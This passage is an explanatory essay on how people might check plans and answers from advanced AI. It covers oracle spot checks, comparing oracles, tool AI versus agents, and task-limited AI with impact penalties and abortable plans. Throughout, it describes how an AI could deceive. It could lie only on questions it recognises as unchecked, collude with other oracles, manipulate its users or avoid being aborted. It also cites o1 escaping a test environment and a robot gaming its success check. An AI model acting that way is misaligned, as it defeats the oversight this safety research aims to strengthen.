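Armstrong hopes that the risk of getting caught would also encourage an oracle to behave well. That is plausible if the oracle's scheme required many false answers. If it needed thirty lies, the ministry would catch it 96% of the time. An oracle that needed only one lie would go undetected 90% of the time, so the threat would deter it only if it had a lot to lose.

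Whether a 0.3% error rate is acceptable depends on how much damage one answer can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect more data and retrain the system. Spot checks suit this situation because they measure average behaviour. The advice to ask questions with reversible answers is therefore important, because without it a low error rate may provide little protection. A ministry could accept a few bad designs in every thousand if it used the oracle to design spare parts for its spraying pumps, but not if it used the oracle to design gene drives.

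Rejecting everything after one error is also severe. An oracle that made an honest mistake once in every 1,000 answers would fail the test about 63% of the time, even though the ministry might find it very useful. Officials could forgive small mistakes, but then they would have to tell honest mistakes from lies, and a clever oracle could disguise its lies as small mistakes.

All these figures assume that the checkers recognise every wrong answer they examine. If they recognised only one in ten, a clean sample would put the error rate below about 3%, not 0.3%. If the oracle's harmful answers were exactly the ones people miss, as could happen if answers were selected for getting past the checkers, even a very large clean sample would give no information about them. This is a good reason to ask only questions people could answer for themselves. A team that works out its own answer before reading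 the oracle's is more likely to notice a wrong answer than a team that reads a persuasive answer first and then looks for mistakes.

### Why the oracle must not recognise the test

A sample is informative only if the checked answers resemble the ones people will use. Armstrong therefore insists that users choose which questions to check after the oracle has answered them, a rule he compares to double blindness. He rules out special test questions because an oracle that can deduce which questions will be checked may answer them differently.

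Suppose the ministry mixed 1,000 questions about past outbreaks, whose answers it already knew, with 9,000 questions about next year. An oracle that could tell the two groups apart could answer truthfully about every past outbreak and lie about next year. It would get a perfect score on the questions the ministry could check, and every answer the ministry went on to use would be false.

A question that nobody can answer causes the same problem. If officials included a question about the long-term effects of a gene drive, they could never check the answer, and finding no errors in a sample of the other answers would not justify believing it. The scheme therefore offers speed more than new insight. People get thousands of answers that they could eventually have worked out themselves, but they have no statistical grounds for trusting the oracle's answers to questions they cannot check.

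The ministry would also have to choose its sample in a way the oracle could not predict, for example by rolling dice, and should not act on any answer until the sample had passed. Later answers would need a new sample, because an oracle might answer truthfully until it learned of some change in the world, such as a new government or a breakthrough in code-breaking, and then start lying. Armstrong suggests resetting the oracle after each run, which would prevent certain kinds of long-term plan from emerging.

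He is less convinced by "honey-pots", which are temptations, such as extra computing resources, that the designers leave within the oracle's reach but instruct it not to take. They could reveal disobedience early in development, but he considers them nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise such an obvious trap. The advantage of random checks is that even an oracle that knows the whole procedure cannot tell which of its answers people will check.

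### Comparing several oracles

Armstrong and colleagues also suggest comparing the answers of several oracles, which does not require anyone to know the right answer. The ministry would build different oracles, prevent them from communicating and ask them all the same question. If their answers conflicted, at least one would be wrong.

A lie would succeed only if all the oracles told the same one. Suppose the ministry asks three oracles which one of 21 districts has an unreported outbreak. If each oracle picked one of the 20 false answers at random, the chance that all three would agree is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400. They could agree on the true answer much more easily, because each can work it out from the evidence and expect the others to do the same. Game theorists call an answer that people can converge on without communicating a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. An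 oracle that wanted to avoid contradicting the others would have a reason to tell the truth even if it did not value truth. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought it possible to get useful work from an oracle whose goals are not aligned with its users', and this would be one way to do it.

But the truth is not always the only answer the oracles could expect each other to give. If all three wanted access to the internet and the ministry asked whether access would improve their forecasts, each could guess that the others would say yes. Armstrong thinks the method is most likely to work if the oracles are very different and do not know each other's motivations. He suggests restricting the information they receive to help with this, but he also argues that a superintelligence could deduce a huge amount from any question people asked it, so it might be hard to stop the oracles from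 working out what the others wanted.

Agreement between oracles is also weaker evidence of the truth when a question has few possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any oracles that lie about it will agree. Armstrong recommends short answers because they make it harder for an oracle to manipulate people, but limiting the length also limits the number of possible answers.

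Honest oracles can also share a mistake. If the developers trained all of them on hospital records, the oracles might all overlook people who died of malaria at home. On open-ended requests, honest oracles may disagree, because there may be several good malaria programmes and each of the three could recommend a different one. The ministry would learn more by choosing one programme and asking all three how many deaths it would prevent.

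Comparing oracles can also expose one that is withholding an answer. *How to safely use an optimizer* considers a user who sets a difficult problem, gets no answer and is tempted to try an easier version. The oracle might have had an answer to the original problem but withheld it until the user relaxed the requirements enough to allow a dangerous answer. If a different oracle solved the original problem, the user would have reason to suspect the first.

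Armstrong grouped spot checks, honey-pots and comparisons as "checks and balances" and judged them "probably too uncertain to rely on". He saw more room for progress in shaping an oracle's goals, for example by making it indifferent to how its answers affect people. He and his colleagues also worried that a capable oracle could persuade its operators to give it more power, and checking the facts in its answers might not prevent this.

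### When an accurate answer leaves out what matters

An answer can pass all these checks and still mislead people. An oracle cannot tell the ministry everything it has worked out about a malaria programme, so it has to simplify. A shorter answer is easier to check but leaves more out.

Suppose the ministry asks whether a new insecticide will reduce deaths in the northern province over the next two years. The oracle correctly says yes, but it does not mention that mosquitoes will become resistant in the third year and that deaths will then rise above their old level. A team that spent months checking the answer would confirm it, and three honest oracles would all agree. The answer would not count as an error in the sample of 1,000, because it is true.

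The ministry could require the oracle to include everything important, but then the checkers would have to judge what is important. This weakens one of Armstrong's arguments for building oracles. He points out that libertarians, communists, environmentalists and religious groups would disagree about the goals of an AI that acted for itself, but could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. They could probably agree about whether a net kills mosquitoes, but would be less likely to agree about whether a one-page summary of the malaria programme could leave out its effect on bees, or the fact that sprayers would enter people's homes without permission.

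Armstrong later suggested a *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, which avoids the need to define truth. The oracle makes a selection, and people confirm afterwards how good it was. They might ask it to pick the share that will rise most over the next year, then check the prices a year later. Because people see the answer at the start and may act on it, the oracle has to allow for their reaction. Armstrong accepts that this could make it less accurate. An oracle that could have picked the best share if nobody had heard its answer might manage only one of the top ten.

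Asking a checkable question replaces a judgement about whether an answer is true and complete with a measurement that anyone can make. This works well for shares if investors care only about the price. The ministry could ask which of its districts will record the largest fall in malaria deaths and confirm the answer a year later, but a district could lower its recorded deaths by discouraging testing.

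## Tool AI: a planner whose user decides what to carry out

Armstrong and colleagues designed their checks for an oracle that might try to mislead its users. Karnofsky thought developers could avoid that problem by building a planner with no aims of its own. He argued this in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked on AI safety. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. Karnofsky complained that the Institute assumed any very capable AI would have a utility function, meaning a formula for scoring outcomes, and would act to maximise its score.

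### Planning a route

In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched how his planner would work. It turns the user's request into a measure for scoring outcomes. Then, for each possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the action if its score is the highest so far. It reports the highest-scoring action to the user instead of carrying it out.

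Karnofsky argued that neither the calculation nor the report is an instruction to maximise anything. The program might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery when it displayed its results.

His example, Google Maps, shows how much a user can check when the conditions are good. A driver can see that a suggested route starts and ends in the right places, compare it with her usual one, and change the settings if she dislikes motorways. She can't confirm that no faster route exists, but a slightly slow route delays her by only a few minutes. She will know within the hour whether the estimated journey time was right, and she can leave the route at any junction. The map also shows the plan in terms she already uses, such as roads and turns, and rates it on journey time, which is close to what she cares about.

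Even here, the display doesn't show the user everything. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that thousands of drivers who each take the route that is best for one car can make traffic worse for everybody, which no driver could discover by inspecting her own route. Gwern adds that Google presumably keeps testing changes to Google Maps to see which ones increase its use, so the service as a whole may pursue a goal even if the route finder does not.

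Karnofsky expected critics to object that a planner would have to act in order to gather data. He answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few simple queries that its developers had judged safe. If more data would help, it would recommend collecting them and explain why. His proposal also allowed people to drop particular review steps later, once experience had shown that the system worked as intended.

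### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected to the idea that a planner could consider every possible action. Even Google Maps does not examine every route, and on harder problems a planner could examine only a tiny fraction of the options. A Rubik's Cube has simple rules, and anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution. Yet by Yudkowsky's account, researchers needed about thirty years to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20 moves, and they still could not compute the shortest solution for every position. A general planner would have to settle for a good plan, and which one it found would depend partly on which plans its search method could easily generate. A ministry could therefore understand the measure perfectly and still not know why the planner had proposed one malaria programme instead of another.

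Yudkowsky listed four parts of Karnofsky's sketch that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good plans without trying them all, and explaining the result. An agent needs at least the first three as well. Leaving out the instruction to act would therefore remove little of the difficult work, and he concluded that a tool would need the same kind of safety specialists as an agent. This argument concerns how hard a tool is to build, and a user's veto could still be worth having. Yudkowsky said he had not got far in stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

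For plan checking, the most important part of a tool AI is the part that explains the result. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing. If the player asked why, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a score at the end of each branch. His other example was a DNA sequence for a protein that would supposedly cure cancer. Doctors could read every letter of the sequence and still be unable to confirm that the protein would fold into the shape the planner predicted.

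Doctors can get round this by having a laboratory make the protein and test it. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaFold can also now predict the shapes of many proteins accurately. But when a laboratory tests the protein, doctors are relying on the experiment to check it, and the display has only given them something to test. The ministry has no equivalent experiment for most of a national malaria programme.

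Yudkowsky argued that a planner made to prefer plans its user can understand would be choosing explanations for their effect on a person, and its developers would have to specify which effect they wanted. A commenter, Viliam Bur, gave an example of how rewarding accurate beliefs could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner answers, with 99.999% confidence, that he will soon die. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the developers rewarded good results instead, the planner might tell people falsehoods that led them towards whatever it scored as good. If they rewarded happiness, it might persuade people to take drugs.

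### Choosing what to show

Karnofsky answered that the display should not aim at any effect. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, he proposed one fixed routine for printing the plan and another for answering questions about its effects, neither driven by a utility function. People would examine the plan, adjust the measure until the plan seemed safe and desirable, and carry it out by other means. They would consider automating more only after repeated success. He described this using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He chose AIXI because it was unusually precise, though he did not think it was a promising way to build anything.

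Yudkowsky said that AIXI could not represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind. It scores only its own sensory input, so a ministry could ask it for a low figure in a column of recorded deaths but not for fewer deaths. Its predictions also combine an enormous number of programs, each of which may represent the world differently, so no simple printing routine could put those predictions into words. He allowed that someone might one day build a planner whose reasoning people could read directly, but thought this would at least be hard.

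His most useful objection for plan checking applies to any planner. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Every action has too many consequences for anyone to hear them all, so the system has to know that she values the music before it can list the loss as worth mentioning. A rule that it must report every change to a computer file would catch a plan that overwrote people's music, but it would also produce endless reports about the system's own files.

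Suppose the ministry's planner predicts 10,000 effects of a malaria programme, and officials have time to read about 100. Any one of five of these effects would be reason enough to reject the programme. If the display picked its 100 at random, officials would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the five. The display therefore has to select the effects officials would object to, which takes much of the same knowledge of human values that an agent would need to act safely. The standard is somewhat lower for a display, because flagging fifty harmless effects only wastes officials' time, whereas an agent might act on the same misjudgement.

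Karnofsky replied that software developers solve this problem all the time. He could not have followed the internal calculations of Google Maps, but its interface still helped him understand what it recommended and why. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its engineers had good interfaces for that purpose, though neither man had checked.

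The Google Maps example only partly supports Karnofsky's argument. Its designers knew beforehand that drivers care about time, distance and tolls, so they could write a fixed routine to display them. Nobody could list in advance what users will care about when a planner accepts any request. By the end of the exchange, Karnofsky found it plausible that very capable AI would need a substantially different approach from normal software. He still did not see why that was a reason to prove a system safe before running it rather than develop it as a tool.

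A reader called Eli later tried to design a planner that would avoid the pitfalls Yudkowsky had described. It would generate many plans and use a model of the user to rank them by how much the user would like them. Eli avoided ranking them by how likely the user was to approve them, because that would reward deception. The planner would let people explore a simulation of each plan, write textbooks explaining any science it had invented for the plan, and point out the consequences most likely to upset the user.

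The weakness is that the same model both ranks the plans and selects the warnings. If it contained no information about officials' concern for bees, a programme that wiped out bees could rank first with no warning about them. Eli recognised this danger and suggested that teams of people explore the simulations at great length and prefer reversible plans. Using separately developed models for ranking and for warnings would also help.

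### What a powerful search can find

Bostrom's criticism of tools does not depend on the software having goals. A programmer who cannot work out how to do something may specify what counts as success and let a program search for a solution. The solution may meet the specification in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The circuit worked, but when the researchers examined it, they first concluded that it shouldn't. They eventually discovered that it was acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers.

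These researchers were experts who had the complete design, and nothing in it was deliberately hidden. They could also measure a working circuit, and doing so showed them that their first judgement was wrong. Officials reading a plan for a malaria programme would have to judge it before seeing whether it worked.

Bostrom also worries about the search itself. A sophisticated program could plan its own search, deciding which data to gather and how to use its computing resources. A plan that improved its chances of success might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. If the program acted on that plan, the harm would come before the user had seen any proposal to veto. Karnofsky's fixed data and lack of an execution step are a sensible defence, but they work only if the search cannot affect anything outside itself, which is harder to ensure when a planner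 can run its own programs and use the internet.

*Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 post, describes how the user could bring about the same result. The best plan for a goal makes good use of everything the user controls, including the AI. The ministry might therefore find that the top-ranked malaria programme puts the planner in charge of running it. Officials would see this recommendation and could refuse it, but they might be turning down the most effective option.

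### The cost of waiting for a person

Karnofsky expected most advanced AI to take the form of tools because most software he knew of already worked that way. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the software that people interact with. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval. Programmers usually leave people out when consulting them is too much trouble or adds too little.

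Gwern turned this into a prediction about competition. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, improving the algorithm cannot make the system more than twice as fast. The incentive to remove the person grows as the machine improves. Suppose a planner takes an hour to write a plan and an official takes an hour to approve it. Removing the official would double the speed. If a better planner needs 36 seconds, the process still takes just over an hour, and removing the official would make it about 100 times faster.

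Gwern uses chess as an example in which the quality of decisions mattered as well as their speed. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves the computer suggested, but still contributed a good deal. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

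This is good evidence that a person with a veto can make results worse. But chess players can count their wins and losses, so they know when to stop overruling the computer, while a ministry may never learn whether its vetoes helped. It may also reasonably keep a checker who makes the average plan slightly worse if she sometimes prevents a disaster. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare catastrophes could slow or stop the move to agents, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

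Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose what to study, how long to compute and which experiments to try. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. However, many of the actions in Gwern's examples take place inside a computer during training, so developers could train a planner this way and still limit it to displaying plans. The argument challenges Karnofsky's claim that the planner would have no aims more than it challenges his claim that the user could keep the final decision.

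Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore theories about making agents safe, so the right response was to stop them with security measures. Such measures may work against a rogue programmer, but they are less helpful against an ordinary company that removes approval steps one at a time because its customers find them tedious.

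### Services that check one another

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could have nearly all the benefits of advanced AI without handing their important decisions to an agent. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task. Some would develop new services. Together they could do anything a single general agent could, including designing products and conducting medical research, without any one system pursuing a broad goal in the world.

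The important feature for plan checking is that one service can examine another's work. For example, one could propose a medical research programme, while others look for its risks, describe its likely effects on people and predict which effects would concern them. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the points most likely to matter. Drexler thinks this would work even if the proposers and critics were superintelligent, because systems could collude to deceive people only under "peculiar and fragile preconditions".

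Even without collusion, services could share a mistake, just as honest oracles can. Drexler also concedes that human oversight is "not enough to avoid enormous problems". Systems that compete for customers may learn to please people while harming them, as some foods and news stories already do. He warns that services working together might behave like an agent that nobody designed, and that somebody could use them to build an agent.

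Drexler answers the argument from competition by saying that speed matters much more in some decisions than in others. Trading firms and missile defences may have to let machines act, but choosing a long-term strategy takes longer and has higher stakes. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options. Drexler would have it offer several, dropping one only if another was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The ministry might see a cheap programme, a fast one and one with few side effects, and decide how to weigh those qualities.

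He adds that a leader short of time could scan a menu of excellent options and make a "quick, gut choice". The leader would still make the decision, but would hardly be vetting the options, and would rely entirely on the services that screened them to catch any hidden fault.

### Products in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. A month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By 2026 such agents were ordinary products. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that companies are making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. They also argue that training AI to solve harder problems tends to make it act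 more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. One example they give is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

But companies have not removed human approval altogether. Claude Code normally requires approval before it runs a command that could change something, although users can approve some commands in advance or turn off most of the requests. It also has a planning mode, which describes its proposed changes and waits for the user to agree. This is close to what Karnofsky described. It supports his claim that developers can separate planning from execution, but not his expectation that the tool would be the default, because the same product carries out the plan once the user approves it.

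Drexler's prediction has held up less clearly. He expected developers to combine many specialised components, but a single general model now often writes the plan, carries it out and reviews the result. He defines services by the tasks they perform, so one model could in principle provide several. But a reviewer that is a second copy of the planner may well miss the same errors.

His distinction between fast and slow decisions fits current practice better. A programmer typically decides what to build and whether to release it, while the agent chooses hundreds of commands in between. But a small step can have large consequences. An agent can delete a database with one command, and a programmer who has turned off approval requests will find out only afterwards.

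## Task-limited AI: previews, questions to the user and limits on side effects

A coding agent that drafts a plan, waits for approval and then carries it out works much like a genie with a preview. Yudkowsky's Task AGI, which completes bounded orders one at a time, adds limits on what the system may do between approvals and lets it question its user before and during the work. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* says these questions are an advantage only if the system recognises when a situation is ambiguous. If the limits work, they rule out many of the worst plans before anyone reads them, so people have less to check.

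### Understanding the order

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A safe system would do that and nothing else. An unsafe one might paint everything in case some of it counted as a car, use cheaper white paint and shine pink lights on the cars, or build nanomachines that kept replicating after the last car was pink.

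The system first has to learn what the order refers to. If the user holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this", the system receives only pixels. It could conclude that its job is to get more pink pixels in front of the webcam, or to make people photograph cars.

A commenter on the same page described a real case he had heard about from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where the block looked to its cameras as if it were inside. The commenter thought the team had fixed this by giving the robot data on its joint positions.

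Questions to the user help when the system can tell that its instructions have more than one reading. Suppose it was trained to recognise camouflaged tanks from photographs, but all the tank photographs were taken on sunny days and all those of empty forest on cloudy days. It may have learned "tank", "sunny day" or "bright picture". Yudkowsky wants the system to notice that several simple concepts fit and to ask which one the user meant. In the car example, it might ask whether toy cars count. The user can answer in seconds, but she might never notice a line in a long plan that assumed they do count.

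The system is also supposed to ask before it develops any new technology or takes control of new resources. If it applies this rule correctly, the user does not have to search the plan for such steps.

But a question can also influence the person who answers it. Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation* that a system that follows instructions will by default forecast more success if it receives easier ones. His *User maximization* traces the problem to the formula the designers write. If they tell the system to maximise the chance that it carries out the user's instructions, and it can affect those instructions, they have told it to seek easier ones. It might then ask about toy cars in a way that encouraged the user to exclude lorries as well. To avoid this, the designers would have to treat the instructions as fixed and keep them out of what the system optimises.

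### Avoiding large side effects

People would find it very hard to list every effect they would consider bad. A low-impact system would instead avoid large effects in general, in the hope that "large" is much easier to define than "bad". Arbital's *Low impact* sketches one possible measure, which compares a plan with a baseline in which the system does nothing:

impact of a plan = expected distance between the outcome of the plan and the outcome of doing nothing

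The system would subtract from the plan's score a penalty proportional to this distance. Replicating nanomachines would change far more of the world than ordinary paint, so they would score worse, and the user would not have to catch them in the preview.

The sketch fails in several ways. A system that had to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged. It might also alter its programmers' brains so that they behaved as if it had done nothing. In addition, any action eventually changes the movement of air all over the planet. If every plan therefore receives the maximum penalty, painting a car is penalized as much as causing a hurricane on purpose, and the penalty no longer discourages anything.

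Stuart Armstrong noticed a problem with the baseline too. If two systems share a task that either would finish alone, each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference, because the other would have done the same. Together they could have an enormous impact that neither counts.

It is also hard to say which effects the penalty should ignore. People should be able to notice that their cars are pink, so the system must not count their noticing as damage and try to prevent it. The designers could exempt everything that follows from the finished task, but that would also exempt paint that keeps replicating. Telling these cases apart seems to require judging which effects are bad, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

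Arbital suggests a more modest use that avoids this objection. The system could sort the expected effects of its plan by size and report the largest to its operators, who would decide which to accept. A ministry with time to read only 100 of 10,000 predicted effects could then choose which to read without relying on the system to know what officials value. Officials would probably see a predicted collapse in the bee population. But people can care a great deal about small effects, such as the loss of Yudkowsky's grandmother's music collection, which would rank near the bottom of the list.

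### Staying close to familiar examples

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* considers a system that is shown five burritos and five other objects, then asked to make another burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might allow a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because none of the other objects contained any. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum to the negative examples might still not teach the system to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine.

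A conservative concept is simple but includes as little as possible. If a person accepts the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28, "odd numbers" fits the answers, but "odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative. A conservative system shown five burritos, none of them poisonous, would make one very similar to them, so the people giving the examples would not have to think of every poison beforehand.

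The same idea applies to methods. A conservative planner would cook the burrito with ingredients from a shop instead of assembling it with nanomachines, and would paint cars with spray guns. This could help a checker a lot, because she can judge familiar steps from experience. The thirteenth-century readers of Yudkowsky's air-conditioner design would have found it easier to judge a plan to dig a cellar.

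When an unusual step is better than any familiar one, the system could flag it for the user to approve, though according to Arbital this would have "the standard problems with user checking". The user would have fewer steps to check, but they would be the ones she knows least about. If the ministry's planner flagged only the gene drive in a long malaria programme, officials would have much less to read, but the gene drive would be no easier to judge.

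### Searching less hard

A system told to paint just one car pink may still go to extremes, because it can always raise the probability that at least one car is pink, say from 0.999 to 0.9999, by painting more of them. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that telling the system to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success would not rule out extreme plans, since one with a 99.999999% chance would also qualify.

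The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a system called a quantilizer, which aims for a random result from, for example, the best 1% of possibilities instead of looking for the single best one.

The main benefit for people who check plans is that this weakens selection for harmful plans they would approve. In the earlier example, the ten harmful malaria programmes that officials would always approve ranked first out of a million. The table shows what happens if the planner searches the whole pool but picks at random from some of the top-ranked programmes.

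| Programmes the planner picks from | Chance that it presents a harmful one that passes |
|---|---|
| The top 1 | 100% |
| The top 100 | 10% |
| The top 1,000 | 1% |
| The top 10,000 (1%) | 0.1% |
| All 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

Picking at random from the top 1% makes any particular kind of mistake at most 100 times as likely as picking at random from the whole pool would. This guarantee is therefore useful only if ordinary proposals are rarely harmful. The ministry would also have to accept a programme that was good but perhaps not the best. Arbital adds that if good long-term outcomes are very unlikely by default, a quantilizer would probably fail to achieve them.

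A system that searches less is also less likely to get around the other limits. For example, a system that tried to minimize its impact would be more likely to find a flaw in the impact measure than one that stopped once its impact was fairly low. But a system that avoids effort might build a second AI to do the job, and the second AI might not limit its own effort. Yudkowsky regards preventing this as the central unsolved problem of mild optimization.

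### Approving the plan and stopping it

Suppose the system now presents a preview of its plan for the cars. The plan is to order a stated number of tonnes of paint, hire crews and work through one country at a time. The system lists the largest effects it expects, such as fumes and a shortage of other colours, and flags one unfamiliar step, using a new paint that dries in a minute. The user might reject the new paint, approve the rest and let the work begin.

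If something goes wrong after that, she needs a way to stop the plan, and switching off the AI may not be enough. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has already built self-replicating nanomachines, which would keep working after it was switched off. In an abortable plan, the work done so far and the steps for abandoning it would together have very little impact. The AI would therefore build the nanomachines so that all of them, including the copies, destroyed themselves on command.

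Requiring plans to be abortable makes the original approval less important, because the user can look at the first thousand pink cars and change her mind. She still has to notice the problem in time, and designers need a sound measure of impact to know whether a plan is abortable. Some plans, such as releasing a gene drive, may not be abortable.

How the system evaluates being aborted also matters. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay from 2007, describes an imaginary machine that steers events towards whatever its user specifies. It has a "regret button", and it scores any future in which the user presses the button as extremely bad. When the user reaches for the button, the machine avoids the bad score by making a burning beam fall and crush him before he can press it. Teaching a painting system to avoid being aborted could create the same incentive.

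### What the user still has to verify

Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification* divides the problem into three parts. The system must be able to identify outcomes that count as completing the task. It must be able to produce an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The user must be able to verify that the plan is acceptable by asking further questions.

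Limits on side effects help mainly while the system is producing the plan, and they don't show the user whether they have worked this time. A system with a faulty impact measure could present a short list of harmless effects, just as a system with a good measure and a good plan could. The user needs questions that would get different answers in the two cases. For example, she could ask how many people will die next year with the plan and without it, and what causes the deaths in each forecast. Equal totals with different causes would reveal a plan that cures cancer but kills other people to keep the number of deaths the same.

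However, she has to think of that question, and the system has to answer it accurately. She could skip this step if she were certain that every limit worked, but nobody has shown how she could be.

### When a preview helps

Katja Grace doubts that a preview can show people what they most need to know. In a note to *Superintelligence 15*, she imagines a genie that does not fully understand human values but listens carefully and tries to explain its plans. Like any planner, the genie has to leave most of what it foresees out of its explanation. Because it understands people's values fairly well, any remaining mistake is probably subtle, and people are unlikely to notice it unless the genie draws their attention to it.

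Suppose painting ambulances pink would make them harder for other drivers to recognise. If the system knows people would object, it will leave ambulances alone and the preview will not be needed. If it has no idea that anyone might care, the preview will include ambulances in the total number of vehicles without mentioning them separately. The preview helps only in what Grace calls a "middle ground", where the system knows pink ambulances might bother people but is not sure they would.

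Her argument is convincing when the system uses its model of human values to decide what to mention. Reporting effects by size would widen the middle ground, since the system could report a large effect even if that model didn't predict that anyone would object. Questions from the user would widen it too, because somebody who runs an ambulance service would ask about ambulances whether or not the preview mentioned them. But a ministry's experts will only ask about dangers they can imagine.

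### Predicting what the user would say

If the system has to consult a person about every ambiguity, large effect and unusual step, that person will have many questions to answer. In 2015, in the comments on Arbital's page about Task AGI, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over whether the system could answer most of them itself.

Christiano shared Grace's worry that constant oversight would take too much work, and pointed out that the work could multiply. To make one decision well, a person might need advice from other AI systems, which would have questions of their own. If each decision raised ten questions and each question raised ten more, a single decision would require more than 1,000 answers after three rounds.

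He proposed starting with a genie that behaves safely when people are involved and turning it into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original would consult a person, the pseudo-genie would do so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it would predict the person's response and act as if the person had given it.

Christiano made two claims about this design. The weaker one was that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also have failed. The stronger one was that, if the user behaved sensibly, an inaccurate prediction would cause a catastrophe only if it was obviously and badly wrong. A slightly wrong prediction might produce the wrong shade of pink, but he did not expect the system to predict that its user would give an order that would foreseeably kill her. He thought a system could learn that she would not do this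 without understanding the finer points of human values. He set aside one exception, in which the system believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user.

Yudkowsky replied that a plan could be fatal even if the system correctly predicted that the user would approve it. Other pressures in the search might have led the system to a case where she would mistakenly say yes to something extreme that would kill her. The search would then be selecting against the checker, using a model of her instead of the person herself.

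His example does not refute Christiano's weaker claim. If the user would approve the fatal plan when asked, the original genie would kill her too, so it was never safe. But a pseudo-genie could create a new danger by trying out millions of proposals on its model of her, far more than any real official would read. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weaker claim on several conditions, including that the change introduced no new ways of optimising the operator. Christiano had already conceded that something might go wrong if the system optimised its plans to avoid objections, though he thought that should never happen.

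Yudkowsky also thought that most genies worth building would not predict people reliably when it mattered most. He compared the problem to ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The person sees an obvious and serious mistake, but the AI could not have foreseen it from the earlier answers.

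Occasionally consulting people would not reliably catch such a mistake. If the pseudo-genie asked a person about 1% of its decisions, there would be a 99% chance that it did not ask about the tenth barrel. As with Armstrong's random checks, its decisions could be good on average and still include a disastrous one.

Small errors could also add up. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a person would make in about one of every 100 rounds of instructions. Silence is the likeliest response in any single round, so a system that always chose the likeliest response would never predict the remark. If the chance were an independent 1% in each round, a real person would have a 63% chance of speaking up at least once in 100 rounds, and would almost certainly do so in 1,000. The system could partly correct this by choosing responses at random according to their predicted probabilities. Christiano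 had suggested another safeguard, a classifier that would identify instructions with even a 1% chance of a vigorous objection. In this example it might flag every round, which would bring back the burden he wanted to avoid.

Christiano showed that removing most of the human involvement need not add much danger if the original genie is safe and the predictions are accurate. He did not show how to build that genie, or that its predictions would stay accurate in new situations. Yudkowsky described how an accurate prediction could lead to a fatal plan, but he did not show that a system would find such a plan. He expected any fully specified version of Christiano's proposal to kill its operator, and he expected Christiano to disagree for reasons that could not be settled mathematically.

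Yudkowsky's alternative was also unproved. He thought it would probably be much easier to teach a system to avoid unnecessary effects and report large ones than to teach it all of human values. Christiano doubted that anyone could define harmlessness without predicting what the user would call harm. The pink-car example supports his doubt, because it is hard to exempt people's surprise at their cars without also exempting the replicating paint.

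### Building in the limits or learning them

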